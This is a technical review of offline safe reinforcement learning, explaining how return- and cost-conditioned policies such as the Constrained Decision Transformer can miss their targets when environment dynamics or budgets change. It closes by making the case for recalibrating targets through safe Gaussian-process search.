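# Fixed and recalibrated targets for offline-trained control policies when the environment's dynamics change

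## How a policy learned from logged data is given its targets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed record of past behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in an environment, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its policy, the rule for picking an action in each situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes the offline record as a static set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The algorithm has to learn the best policy it can from this record, and the policy is used in the environment only after training has ended.

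The approach is most appealing where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat a patient, but patient records already show what physicians did and what happened next. Driving and robotics are similar.

Some offline policies take two extra numbers as inputs when they run, a reward target and a limit on safety cost. An operator can change these numbers between runs to get bolder or more cautious behaviour from a single trained policy. What the numbers mean depends on the training environment, where the logged data were collected. They can be misleading if the deployment environment, where the policy is used, responds differently to the same actions.

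### The constrained decision problem

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that fix how actions change the state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r$, and a cost function $c$ that charges a non-negative amount at each step for unsafe behaviour. In many test problems the cost is 1 on a step that breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, so the total simply counts violations. An episode $\tau$ is one run from start to finish. Write $R(\tau)$ for its total reward, or return, and $C(\tau)$ for its total cost. With a budget $b$, the largest total cost allowed in one episode, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]$, among all policies whose average cost satisfies

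$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le b .$$

The constraint applies to the average cost across episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 20 in the other half satisfies a budget of 10, but its violation rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget, is 50%. A policy can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Most earlier offline methods attached a penalty weight to the cost and adjusted the weight during training until the estimated cost met the budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identified two weaknesses in this approach. First, it is sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. When an algorithm only maximises reward, an estimate that is uniformly too high or too low does no harm, because the ranking of policies stays the same. But a cost estimate is compared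 with a fixed budget, so a small underestimate produces an unsafe policy and a small overestimate produces an overly cautious one. Second, the budget is set before training, so changing it requires retraining.

### Conditioning on a desired return

Their alternative builds on the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced without any safety constraint. They treated control as a sequence prediction problem, much like predicting the next word of a text. Take a logged episode and compute, for every step $t$, the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

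$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

This sum is the return-to-go. The episode then becomes a sequence of triples (return-to-go, state, action), and a transformer, the network architecture behind language models, learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. Its input is the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. Training is ordinary supervised learning, with a cross-entropy loss for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones.

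In training, the return-to-go is the reward that the logged episode went on to earn. At run time the future reward is unknown, so the operator supplies a return target instead, which is the reward requested from now to the end of the episode. Policies that take such an input are called return-conditioned.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with shortest paths on a graph, where the walker loses one point for each step until it reaches the goal. They trained the model only on random walks. When they set its target to the highest achievable return at each node, it produced optimal paths that were not in its training data.

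Chen and colleagues varied the return target over a wide range and found that it was highly correlated with the realised return, the reward the policy actually collects, on every task they tried. The two matched almost exactly on the video game Pong and on the simulated runners HalfCheetah and Walker, and on the game Seaquest the model sometimes exceeded the best return in its data. They ran these tests in the same environment that had produced the log.

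They also trained plain imitation models on only the best part of each log, such as the top 10 per cent of steps ranked by episode return. Across a set of robot-control datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where 100 is expert level, and imitation of the top 10 per cent averaged 56.7. This suggests that when data are plentiful, a high return target works roughly like picking out the good episodes and copying them. When data were scarce (1 per cent of a replay log from Atari games), the Decision Transformer was mostly well ahead. Chen and colleagues attributed this to its learning from all the episodes, not just the selected ones.

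### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) adds a token to each step for the cost-to-go, the sum of costs from that step to the end of the episode. At run time, this token holds the cost target, the safety cost the policy may still incur. With a return target of 80 and a cost target of 10, the policy is meant to earn 80 points of reward at a cost of no more than 10.

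Liu and colleagues found that adding only a cost token to a Decision Transformer left it unsafe, and they made two further changes.

One concerns the output. CDT produces a Gaussian distribution over actions and samples from it, where the original model returned a single action. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) - \lambda H[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)]\big],$$

where $o$ stands for the recent targets, states and actions, and the entropy term $H$, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the model for keeping its distribution spread out. Liu and colleagues motivate this with a small example. Suppose three actions earn 1, 2 and 3 points, the third also incurs a cost of 10, and the log contains only the first two. A model that extrapolates the upward trend in reward will take the third action to be both best and safe. A deterministic policy then picks it every time, for an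 expected cost of 10. A policy that samples in proportion to reward picks it half the time, for an expected cost of 5. They offer this as a conjecture about why sampling helps, and leave the theory to future work.

The other change deals with targets that the data cannot satisfy. For any cost $\kappa$ that occurs in the log, let $RF(\kappa)$ be the highest return among episodes with exactly that cost. A pair of targets $(\rho, \kappa)$ with $\rho > RF(\kappa)$ is infeasible, because no logged episode reached that return at that cost. Given such a pair, an ordinary return-conditioned model might meet the return target but exceed the cost target, or meet the cost target but fall short on return, and its training does not determine which.

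CDT settles it by relabelling. Before training, the procedure repeatedly draws a cost $\kappa$ at random from the range in the log, and then a return $\rho$ above $RF(\kappa)$. It looks up the best safe trajectory $\tau^*$, the logged episode with the highest return among those costing at most $\kappa$. It then adds a copy of that episode to the training data, with the states and actions untouched and the targets shifted so that they start at $\rho$ and $\kappa$:

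$$\hat R_t \leftarrow \hat R_t + \rho - R(\tau^*), \qquad \hat C_t \leftarrow \hat C_t + \kappa - C(\tau^*).$$

For example, suppose the best logged episode with a cost of at most 10 earned a return of 60 at a cost of 8. For the infeasible target pair (80, 10), the procedure copies that episode and adds 20 to every return token and 2 to every cost token. The model learns to imitate the best safe episode when the return target is too high for the cost target, so the cost target takes priority.

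Relabelling depends on the log being a reliable guide to which episodes were safe. A poor policy can get lucky once and record a high return at low cost, and relabelling would then make that episode an example to imitate. Liu and colleagues guard against this by sampling among neighbours of the best trajectory, or by filtering out episodes in sparsely populated regions of the cost–return plane. When artificial flukes made up between 0.1 and 2 per cent of one dataset, CDT mostly stayed within its cost limit, though with the filter it exceeded the limit by 32 per cent at the highest proportion of flukes. They concede that the technique may still fail on extremely noisy data.

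### The run-time loop

Once training is over, CDT usually runs as a frozen policy, with its parameters left unchanged. An episode goes as follows.

1. The operator sets a return target $R_1$ and a cost target $C_1$, and the policy receives them along with the initial state.
2. The policy takes the last $K$ steps of targets, states and actions as input, and samples an action.
3. The environment returns a new state, a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$.
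4. The program subtracts both from the targets: $R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t$ and $C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t$.
5. It appends the new targets and state to the history and goes back to step 2, until the episode ends.

A step that earns 2 points and breaks one safety rule changes the targets from (80, 10) to (78, 9). The subtraction keeps the inputs consistent with the training data, where the tokens also shrink as rewards and costs come in. It requires immediate feedback on both reward and cost, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of CDT.

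This arithmetic updates the targets only within an episode. The next episode starts from the same $(R_1, C_1)$, whatever cost the last one incurred, and in this sense the targets are fixed. Target recalibration means changing this starting pair based on outcomes in the deployment environment. If the accumulated cost in an episode exceeds $C_1$, the cost target drops below zero, a value that no logged or relabelled episode contains, and nothing in the loop stops the policy from acting.

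The usual starting pair is the highest return in the data and a cost target equal to the budget, though in the CDT paper the return target only has to be "large enough". This pair is normally infeasible. In all five datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the episode with the highest return had a cost above their budget of 10. Relabelling has to compensate for the gap between that episode's return and the best return within budget, which ranged from 0.5 per cent of the maximum return for a simulated car to 28 per cent for a drone.

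In the CDT paper's tests, the model's realised cost stayed under the limit when the cost target was fixed and the return target rose. Without relabelling, the same model's cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit. When the return target was fixed and the cost target varied, the realised cost followed the cost target closely. This result was later tested under harder conditions.

### Benchmark and early results

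The standard test bed is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which much the same team released a few months later. Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained expert policies under many different cost limits, pooled the resulting episodes and thinned out near-duplicates. The collection holds over 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks. In the velocity tasks, legged or swimming robots such as HalfCheetah and Swimmer have a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for running round a circle but must stay within a region narrower than the circle. In the Goal and Button tasks, a Point or Car robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, at two levels of difficulty (*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, 2024). There are also Push, Run and driving tasks.

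The normalised cost on these tasks is the realised cost divided by the budget. A value of 1 means that the policy's average cost equalled its budget, and anything above 1 counts as unsafe. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 100 is the highest.

The original CDT experiments used a budget of 10 on five tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, one of the simulators later included in DSRL. The figures below are averages over 20 episodes from each of three training runs.

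| Policy | Mean normalised return | Mean normalised cost | Worst task's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.04 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 11.83 |
| CDT without relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.48 | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.02 | 4.55 | 17.53 |

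CDT stayed within the cost budget on all five tasks, but without relabelling it exceeded the budget on every one. Plain imitation of the safe episodes also stayed within budget, but its return was clearly lower. The Decision Transformer with a cost token exceeded the budget on every task, with an average cost of 4.42, or about 2.6 excluding Car-Run. Car-Run also accounts for most of the deterministic CDT's high average cost.

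CDT did worse on the wider benchmark. Liu and colleagues averaged over three budgets per task and reported a normalised cost for CDT of 1.01 on the SafetyGymnasium tasks, which include Goal, Button and velocity, and 1.08 on the Bullet tasks. Within SafetyGymnasium, CDT's normalised cost was only 0.01 and 0.06 on two of the three velocity tasks they tabulated, but it exceeded the budget on every Goal and Button task, by 12 to 68 per cent. They say that CDT struggles on complex tasks with a lot of randomness but is still better balanced than the other methods they compared.

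All of these results are from 2023 and come from tests in the same environments that produced the training data. The benchmark lists safe adaptation to a new environment from a few samples as an open problem.

### What counts as dynamics shift

A dynamics shift is a difference between the training and deployment environments in how actions change the state. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) defines this formally. Let $\hat T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the transition probabilities estimated from the log, and let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the true ones in the deployment environment. Dynamics shift occurs if $\hat T(s' \mid s, a) \neq T(s' \mid s, a)$ for at least one transition that the policy would produce under the estimated dynamics. If the environment were random, almost any finite log would meet this definition, because finite samples don't give the exact probabilities. The paper therefore assumes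 that both environments are deterministic. In one of its examples, a hospital has little data on one patient, so it might train the policy on data from other patients with the same condition, whose bodies respond somewhat differently to the same treatment. The paper's simulated examples change the mass or the joints of a robot.

In their definition, only the transition dynamics $P$ differ between the two environments. The reward function stays the same, as does the cost function in the constrained problem. Total reward and cost can still change, because the same actions now lead through different states.

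A change of budget alters $b$ but not the environment. If the budget falls from 10 to 5, an episode that cost 8 in the log would still cost 8 but would now exceed the budget. The cost target is designed for this case. A change of reward alters $r$ but not the physics, as when a robot that learned to run forwards must now run backwards.

The remaining related problem is easier to confuse with dynamics shift, because it occurs in offline learning even when $P$, $r$, $c$ and $b$ do not change. A policy that improves on the logged behaviour has to act differently from it, and so it reaches states that the log covers thinly or not at all. Levine and colleagues show how quickly mistakes can accumulate as a result. Suppose the log labels every state it contains with the optimal action, and the learned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log. Over an episode of $H$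 steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead the policy to unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner could also collect correct labels in the states its own policy visits, the bound would improve to $H\epsilon$.

A common remedy for this mismatch is to keep the learned policy close to the logged behaviour. This works in an unchanged environment because repeating a logged action in a similar state leads to a similar result. When the dynamics change, the same action can have a different result, so even a policy that copies the logged behaviour perfectly can reach states that do not appear in the log.

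## Why fixed targets fail when the dynamics or the budget change

A return-conditioned policy learns which actions went with which total rewards in the logged data. When an operator sets a target total, the policy picks the actions that went with that total in the log. If the environment changes, the same actions can lead to a different total, but the policy still picks actions based on the logged totals.

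### How a target selects actions

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $x$ be the history of an episode so far, including the current state. Let $\beta(a \mid x)$ be the logged behaviour, meaning the probability that the person or program that produced the data took action $a$ after $x$. Let $f(R \mid x)$ be the probability density of the return $R$ among logged episodes with history $x$, and let $f(R \mid x, a)$ be the same density for those in which $a$ came next. The joint density of action and return factors in two ways:

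$$P(a \mid x, R)\, f(R \mid x) = \beta(a \mid x)\, f(R \mid x, a).$$

Dividing by $f(R \mid x)$ gives the conditioned policy:

$$\pi_R(a \mid x) = \beta(a \mid x)\,\frac{f(R \mid x, a)}{f(R \mid x)} .$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for the policy that training would produce with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to CDT by replacing $R$ with the target pair $z = (R, C)$.

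The fraction is above 1 for actions that made the requested return more likely than usual, and below 1 for actions that made it less likely. So a target reweights the logged behaviour. If an action never followed $x$ in the log, then $\beta(a \mid x) = 0$, and the formula gives that action zero probability for every target.

Both densities depend on the training environment's transition probabilities and on the actions logged in the rest of the episode. A dynamics shift changes how likely each return is after each action, but the policy keeps the old densities.

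Logged behaviour affects return-conditioned policies even when the dynamics stay the same. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a retailer pricing perishable stock over 20 periods. With logs from a sensible pricing rule, a Decision Transformer earned 96.3 per cent of the optimal return, and a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0 per cent. When Rawat kept the market the same but made the logged prices almost entirely random, both fell to 86 per cent, while plain imitation stayed between 95 and 97 per cent. High returns had become rarer in the log, so the return-conditioned policies had less evidence about which prices led to them.

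Brandfonbrener and colleagues also worked out when a target can be trusted. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that a step departs from its usual reward or next state, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over starting states, that a logged episode achieves exactly the target return. If the program also subtracts each reward from the target, then

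$$\text{average target} - \text{expected return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 .$$

For ten steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the bound rises to 10.2, which is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 10. The theorem assumes that the log and the test come from the same environment, so it does not apply if the transitions differ at deployment, even if both environments are perfectly deterministic. Policies can also miss their targets without any shift. Wachi and colleagues found CDT policies whose realised cost was well above or below the cost target.

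### The same behaviour costs more

A constructed example shows how a shift affects the targets. An episode has ten laps, and the policy drives each lap either fast or slow. In the training environment, a fast lap earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, and a slow lap earns 6 at no cost. An episode with $k$ fast laps therefore has a return of $60 + 4k$ and a cost of $2k$. With a budget of 12, the operator sets the return and cost targets to (84, 12), which correspond to six fast laps.

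Suppose the logged driver tossed a coin before every lap, so that $\beta = 0.5$. After a fast first lap, a return of 84 requires exactly five fast laps in the remaining nine, which has probability 126/512. The probability of that return over all logged episodes is 210/1024. The ratio is 1.2, so the conditioned policy starts with a fast lap with probability $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$. This matches the six fast laps in ten that a return of 84 requires. As the targets shrink, the probabilities adjust, and in the training environment the policy always finishes with exactly six fast laps.

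Now suppose the track is wet at deployment. The car slides over the edge line twice as often on fast laps, so a fast lap costs 4. Six fast laps still earn 84, so an operator who watched only the return would not notice that they now cost 24, twice the budget.

If the policy uses the targets only once, at the start, to choose how many fast laps to drive, the repair is simple. The targets (72, 6) correspond to three fast laps, which now incur a cost of 12, so the cost target of 6 is now only a label for a behaviour the policy already knows. Recalibration is most useful here, because the right behaviour is in the log and only its label is out of date.

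### The target pair is no longer achievable

The wet track also lowers the best return achievable at a cost of 12 from 84 in training to 72 at deployment, so the pair (84, 12) is no longer feasible.

CDT's relabelling gives the cost target priority when a pair of return and cost targets is infeasible, but it uses the log to determine feasibility. The pair (84, 12) lies exactly on the log's frontier of best returns, so relabelling treats it as an ordinary request for six fast laps.

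A change of budget can create an infeasible pair of targets even when the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the track is dry and the budget falls from 12 to 4. If the operator lowers only the cost target, the pair becomes (84, 4), but the best logged episode with a cost of 4 earned only 68. A policy that follows the return target drives six fast laps and incurs a cost of 12, while one that follows the cost target drives two fast laps and earns 68. Relabelling can help here because the log's frontier is still correct. The operator could also avoid the conflict by lowering both targets, to (68, 4).

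Tighter budgets sharpen the conflict. Liu and colleagues compare the best logged return within the budget with the best logged return at or above it, and conjecture that the problem gets harder as the second exceeds the first by a wider margin. In the lap example, the best return overall is 100, from ten fast laps, which is 16 points more than the best return within the budget of 12 and 32 points more than the best within a budget of 4.

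Some achievable returns are too rare in the log to be useful targets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem with $H$ steps in which the first action leads to a better or a worse branch. For each extra point of return, logged episodes become ten times rarer on the better branch but only four times rarer on the worse one. Moderately high targets therefore steer the policy towards the worse branch. Only targets above $H/2$ make the better branch the more likely choice, and a logged episode reaches such a return with a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for 20 steps.

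### Running subtraction produces pairs that were never logged

CDT's run-time loop subtracts each reward and cost from its target, which keeps the two targets consistent as long as the dynamics don't change. On the wet track, they become inconsistent from the first fast lap. The table shows the case where the policy drives its fast laps first.

| Fast laps driven | Laps left | Remaining targets | Further fast laps implied by return | Further fast laps implied by cost |
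|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | (84, 12) | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | (74, 8) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | (64, 4) | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | (54, 0) | 3 | 0 |

No logged episode had a remaining return of 74 and a remaining cost of 8 with nine laps to go. In training, a remaining return of 74 would have come with a remaining cost of 10. Both densities in the Bayes formula are zero for this pair, so the fraction is undefined. Wachi and colleagues therefore impose the formula only where its right-hand side is well defined. A trained network still produces an action for such a pair, but the logged data do not determine what that action should be.

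After three fast laps, the remaining targets are (54, 0). Seven slow laps would yield only 42 points, so the policy can't meet both targets. If it follows the cost token, it drives slowly to the end and finishes with a return of 72 and a cost of 12. In that case, running subtraction has corrected for the shift without recalibration. If it follows the return token, it drives three more fast laps and finishes with a return of 84 and a cost of 24.

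Relabelling may give the cost token more influence over the policy's next action. An all-slow episode that starts from the relabelled pair (72, 0) reaches (54, 0) after three laps, and the next action is another slow lap. But the history in that training example contains three slow laps, whereas the deployed policy has just driven three fast ones, so it is hard to predict how the network will respond to the combination.

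Because of this uncertainty, the operator can over-correct. Suppose the operator observes a cost of 24 and recalibrates to (72, 6), the pair that was right without subtraction. If the policy now prioritizes the cost token, the targets fall to (62, 2) after one fast lap and (52, −2) after two. The policy then stops driving fast and finishes with a cost of 8 and a return of 68. This leaves a third of the budget unused, and the return is 4 points below the best achievable within the budget.

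If the network follows the return token instead, (72, 6) leads to three fast laps, with a return of 72 and a cost of 12. The best starting pair therefore depends on which token the network follows. The pair (72, 12) avoids the conflict because it matches the return and cost of an episode with three fast laps on the wet track. After those laps, the remaining targets are (42, 0), which seven slow laps meet. But no logged episode had a return of 72 at a cost of 12, so the policy has to extrapolate from the start.

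Inputs can also drift away from the training data when the environment has not changed. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) found that a Decision Transformer gets worse over long episodes as its recent history becomes less like the histories in its log. This drift is reflected in the model's error in predicting the next state, which rises during the episode and stays high. The method measures this error for several lengths of recent history and discards any whose error exceeds a threshold set on held-out logged data. It then uses a separate value estimate to choose among the actions generated from the remaining histories. This gave higher returns than an ordinary Decision Transformer. The method changes how much history the policy uses and does not adjust the targets.

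### High returns that came from luck

The laps so far have had fixed rewards and costs. When outcomes are random, a high logged return may reflect good luck, which a policy cannot reproduce by copying the logged actions.

In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the log contains two actions equally often. Suppose one is a safe action that always returns 0.9, and the other is a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1, the policy always gambles, because only gambles ever returned 1, and its average return is 0.1. Lowering the target to 0.9 makes the policy always choose the safe action.

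In another of their examples, no target produces the best policy. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad action does so with probability 0.1. The logged behaviour took the good action only 10 per cent of the time and the bad action the other 90 per cent. Since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$, half the logged episodes with a return of 1 used the good action and half used the bad one. With a target of 1, the policy therefore has an average return of 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the log is 0, and using that as the target lowers the average further.

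Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give the exact condition for a target to be reliable. Let $I(\tau)$ be whatever property of the episode the policy conditions on, such as its return. A policy trained on unlimited data can consistently achieve $I(\tau) = z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z).$$

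Learning that an episode met the target must not change the odds of any random event in that episode. A target return usually fails this test because high-return episodes are disproportionately those where chance events went well.

The ESPER method sorts logged episodes into groups so that an episode's group carries no information about chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of the episode's own. In tests on a small gambling task, Connect Four and 2048, ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, and ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, where 1 is the highest possible expected return. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns that conditioning on a learned summary of the future does not help if the summary still contains chance outcomes that the policy cannot reproduce.

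Averages like ESPER's remove the effect of luck within one environment, but they come from the training data, so they too go out of date if the odds change at deployment. Training data can also be misleading if it contains games against a weak opponent. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer addresses this by changing the policy.

Cost targets have the same problem. Suppose a fast lap on the dry track costs either 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. One in 64 of the logged episodes with six fast laps then has a total cost of 0. If the operator asks for (84, 0), the log contains matching episodes, all with six fast laps, because nothing else earns 84. The policy therefore starts on the same plan, which costs 12 on average, and the cost target of 0 does not make it any safer. Once a lap incurs a cost, the cost token becomes negative, and the log has no matching episodes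 to guide the policy.

In their analysis of CDT, Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that a policy can reliably reproduce every logged episode.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the outcome the policy conditions on and the measure used to judge it, rather than to conditioning itself. In the gambling example, a policy with a target of 1 maximises the probability of earning exactly 1, and looks bad only because the test measures average return. When the outcome and the measure match, the paper finds that conditioning improves on the logged behaviour, and that its weakness is excessive caution when actions have little influence on success. CDT's cost target does not meet this matching condition, because a constraint on average cost is not an outcome that any single episode can be labelled with.

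### When no target can help

When the environment changes, the policy can reach states that are not in the log. On the wet track, the car might slide onto gravel, where the logged driver never went. The log then has no data for estimating $\beta$ or either density. A different target may change what the network does on gravel, but the log contains no evidence that the change would help.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this explicit in a second theorem, on learning from finite data. They let $M$ be the largest ratio between how often the ideal conditioned policy visits a state and how often the log does. The return lost to imperfect training is then at most

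$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\, H^2 \sqrt{2L},$$

where $L$ is the model's average prediction error on logged states and $\alpha$ now measures how common the target return is in each state. If the policy reaches a state that is missing from the log, $M$ is infinite and the bound gives no assurance at all. Lowering the target can make $\alpha$ larger, and it may keep the policy out of unfamiliar states in the first place. It does not supply data about those states.

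Even when every state is familiar, there may be no target that keeps the policy within budget. Suppose each slow lap on the wet track has a cost of 2 and each fast lap a cost of 4. Any mixture of these logged behaviours then has a total cost of at least 20 over ten laps, so no target is safe with a budget of 12. A safe episode might require an even slower lap or a stop, but the formula gives both a probability of zero if the logged driver never did either.

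### Experiments under changed or noisier dynamics

The following experiments measured return or task success, so they would not have detected the rise in cost in the lap example, where the return stayed at 84.

Boustati, Chockler and McNamee (2021), in *Transfer learning with causal counterfactual reasoning in Decision Transformers*, tested a Decision Transformer under a dynamics shift. They trained it on episodes from a grid world with one arrangement of six walls, then ran it on 1,000 new arrangements. It reached the goal in fewer than 30 per cent of them. The controller that had generated the training episodes also reached the goal in fewer than 30 per cent, although it used no return target. This suggests that the main problem was unfamiliar states, which no choice of target would have fixed. When they added training episodes from 2,000 other arrangements, the Decision Transformer did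 better.

A milder kind of shift is noise that appears only after training. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) added random disturbances to the actions of trained agents during evaluation. It compared a return-conditioned Decision Transformer with plain imitation and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions and keeps those estimates low for actions that are rare in the log. With good training data and moderate noise, on a quarter of the steps, all three lost a similar amount of performance. With poorer data and stronger noise, on half the steps, CQL held up better than both the Decision Transformer and imitation, even though imitation has no target that could be wrong.

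*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Decision Diffuser, a return-conditioned model that generates a sequence of future states and then infers the action that leads to the next one. In a test of the model, a robot gripper had 60 steps to push a cube onto a marked circle. At each step, the environment had probability $p$ of replacing the chosen action with a random one. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

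| $p$ | Decision Diffuser | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7 | 73.2 | 55.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| 0.10 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.15 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

Ajay and colleagues collected a new dataset of a million steps for each value of $p$, so the training and deployment environments always matched. The test therefore measures the effect of randomness, not of dynamics shift. They attribute the Decision Diffuser's decline to luck in the data. That fits the loss of its 11.5-point lead over CQL, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because random actions make the task harder for any controller. Imitation, which does not condition on returns, lost 73 per cent of its success rate, compared with 51 per cent for the Decision Diffuser and 42 per cent for CQL.

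More recent work confirms that changed dynamics can greatly reduce performance. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) altered simulated robots at test time. Under the mildest changes to how the robots move, two earlier methods for learning across environments lost more than half their performance, while the paper's own method lost 19.3 per cent, falling from 67.4 to 54.4. Under mild changes to the robots' bodies, the earlier methods lost 62.4 and 78.9 per cent, and the new method lost 42.1 per cent. The paper does not present the two earlier methods as return-conditioned, so their losses can't be attributed to misleading targets.

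*Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025) studies a return-conditioned policy and combines data from the original and changed environments. Its method achieved a total normalised return higher than the best competing method's by 63.1 per cent when the robots' bodies changed, 22.8 per cent when their movement changed and 16.1 per cent when gravity changed. The competing methods were also designed to learn across environments, so these gains do not measure how much return a policy would lose if it had only the original data and a fixed target.

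## The case for recalibrating targets: searching for safe ones with Gaussian processes

In the lap example, the right starting pair depended on which target the network followed. The operator could not determine this from the log, but can do so with a few trial episodes. In each one, the operator sets a pair of targets, runs the frozen policy in the deployment environment, and records the return and the cost. These totals include the effects of running subtraction and of any odd behaviour when the targets become inconsistent, so the operator doesn't have to predict either. If the cost is too high, the operator tries another pair.

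The main attraction of recalibration is that it changes only two numbers, so a modest number of risky episodes may be enough to find safe targets. Wachi and colleagues use a CDT with three layers and 128 numbers per token, which has roughly 600,000 weights in a standard layout. Retraining it in the deployment environment would mean changing many of those weights and running partly retrained policies there in the meantime. With recalibration, the operator can also search again with the same policy if the budget changes.

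The log alone is a poor substitute for trials because, as Wachi and colleagues note, a new policy's cost is difficult to estimate from data that another policy collected.

But the trials can be unsafe, because an operator who tried pairs at random would probably exceed the budget several times before finding a good one. Wachi and colleagues designed Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS) to keep the trials within budget as well. It trains a CDT offline, which involves no risk, and then searches for better targets by testing only pairs that are very likely to be safe.

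### Two models of what a target pair produces

PLS relies on Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and track how uncertain the estimate is at every point. As *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) defines the method, it treats the function's values at any finite set of points as random variables with a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(z, z')$ gives the covariance between the values at two points. PLS uses the radial basis function kernel,

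$$k(z, z') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation before any measurement and $\ell$ is the length-scale, the distance over which values stay similar.

Suppose the operator has measured the function at $N$ points, with noise variance $\nu^2$ and results $y_N$. If the prior mean is zero, the updated mean and variance at any point $z$ are

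$$\mu_N(z) = k_N(z)^\top (K_N + \nu^2 I)^{-1} y_N, \qquad \sigma_N^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_N(z)^\top (K_N + \nu^2 I)^{-1} k_N(z).$$

Here $k_N(z)$ lists the covariances between $z$ and the measured points, and $K_N$ contains the covariances among the measured points. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance falls near measured points, whatever the results were.

For example, with $s = 1$ and $\ell = 5$, the values Wachi and colleagues set for cost, a single measurement with almost no noise lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2 at a distance of one unit. At five units the standard deviation is 0.8, and at fifteen it is still practically 1.

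In PLS, a point $z = (R, C)$ is a pair of starting targets. Wachi and colleagues model the average realised return $J_r(z)$ and cost $J_c(z)$ with separate Gaussian processes for simplicity, although the two may be correlated. Each measurement is an average over 20 episodes with the same starting pair. Within each episode, CDT still subtracts the reward and cost received at each step from the targets.

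### Growing the set of safe pairs

The search method is older than return-conditioned policies. It comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting of an unknown system and requires every setting it tries to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used one such algorithm, SafeOpt, to tune the parameters of a drone's controller. SafeOpt started from parameters known to be safe. In each round it considered safe candidates that might beat the current best or enlarge the safe set, and tested the one with the most uncertain performance.

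Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced the StageOpt algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It first expands the set of safe settings, then looks for the best one in that set. They used it to choose electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and reported that it explored a larger safe region and found better stimulation than expert physicians did.

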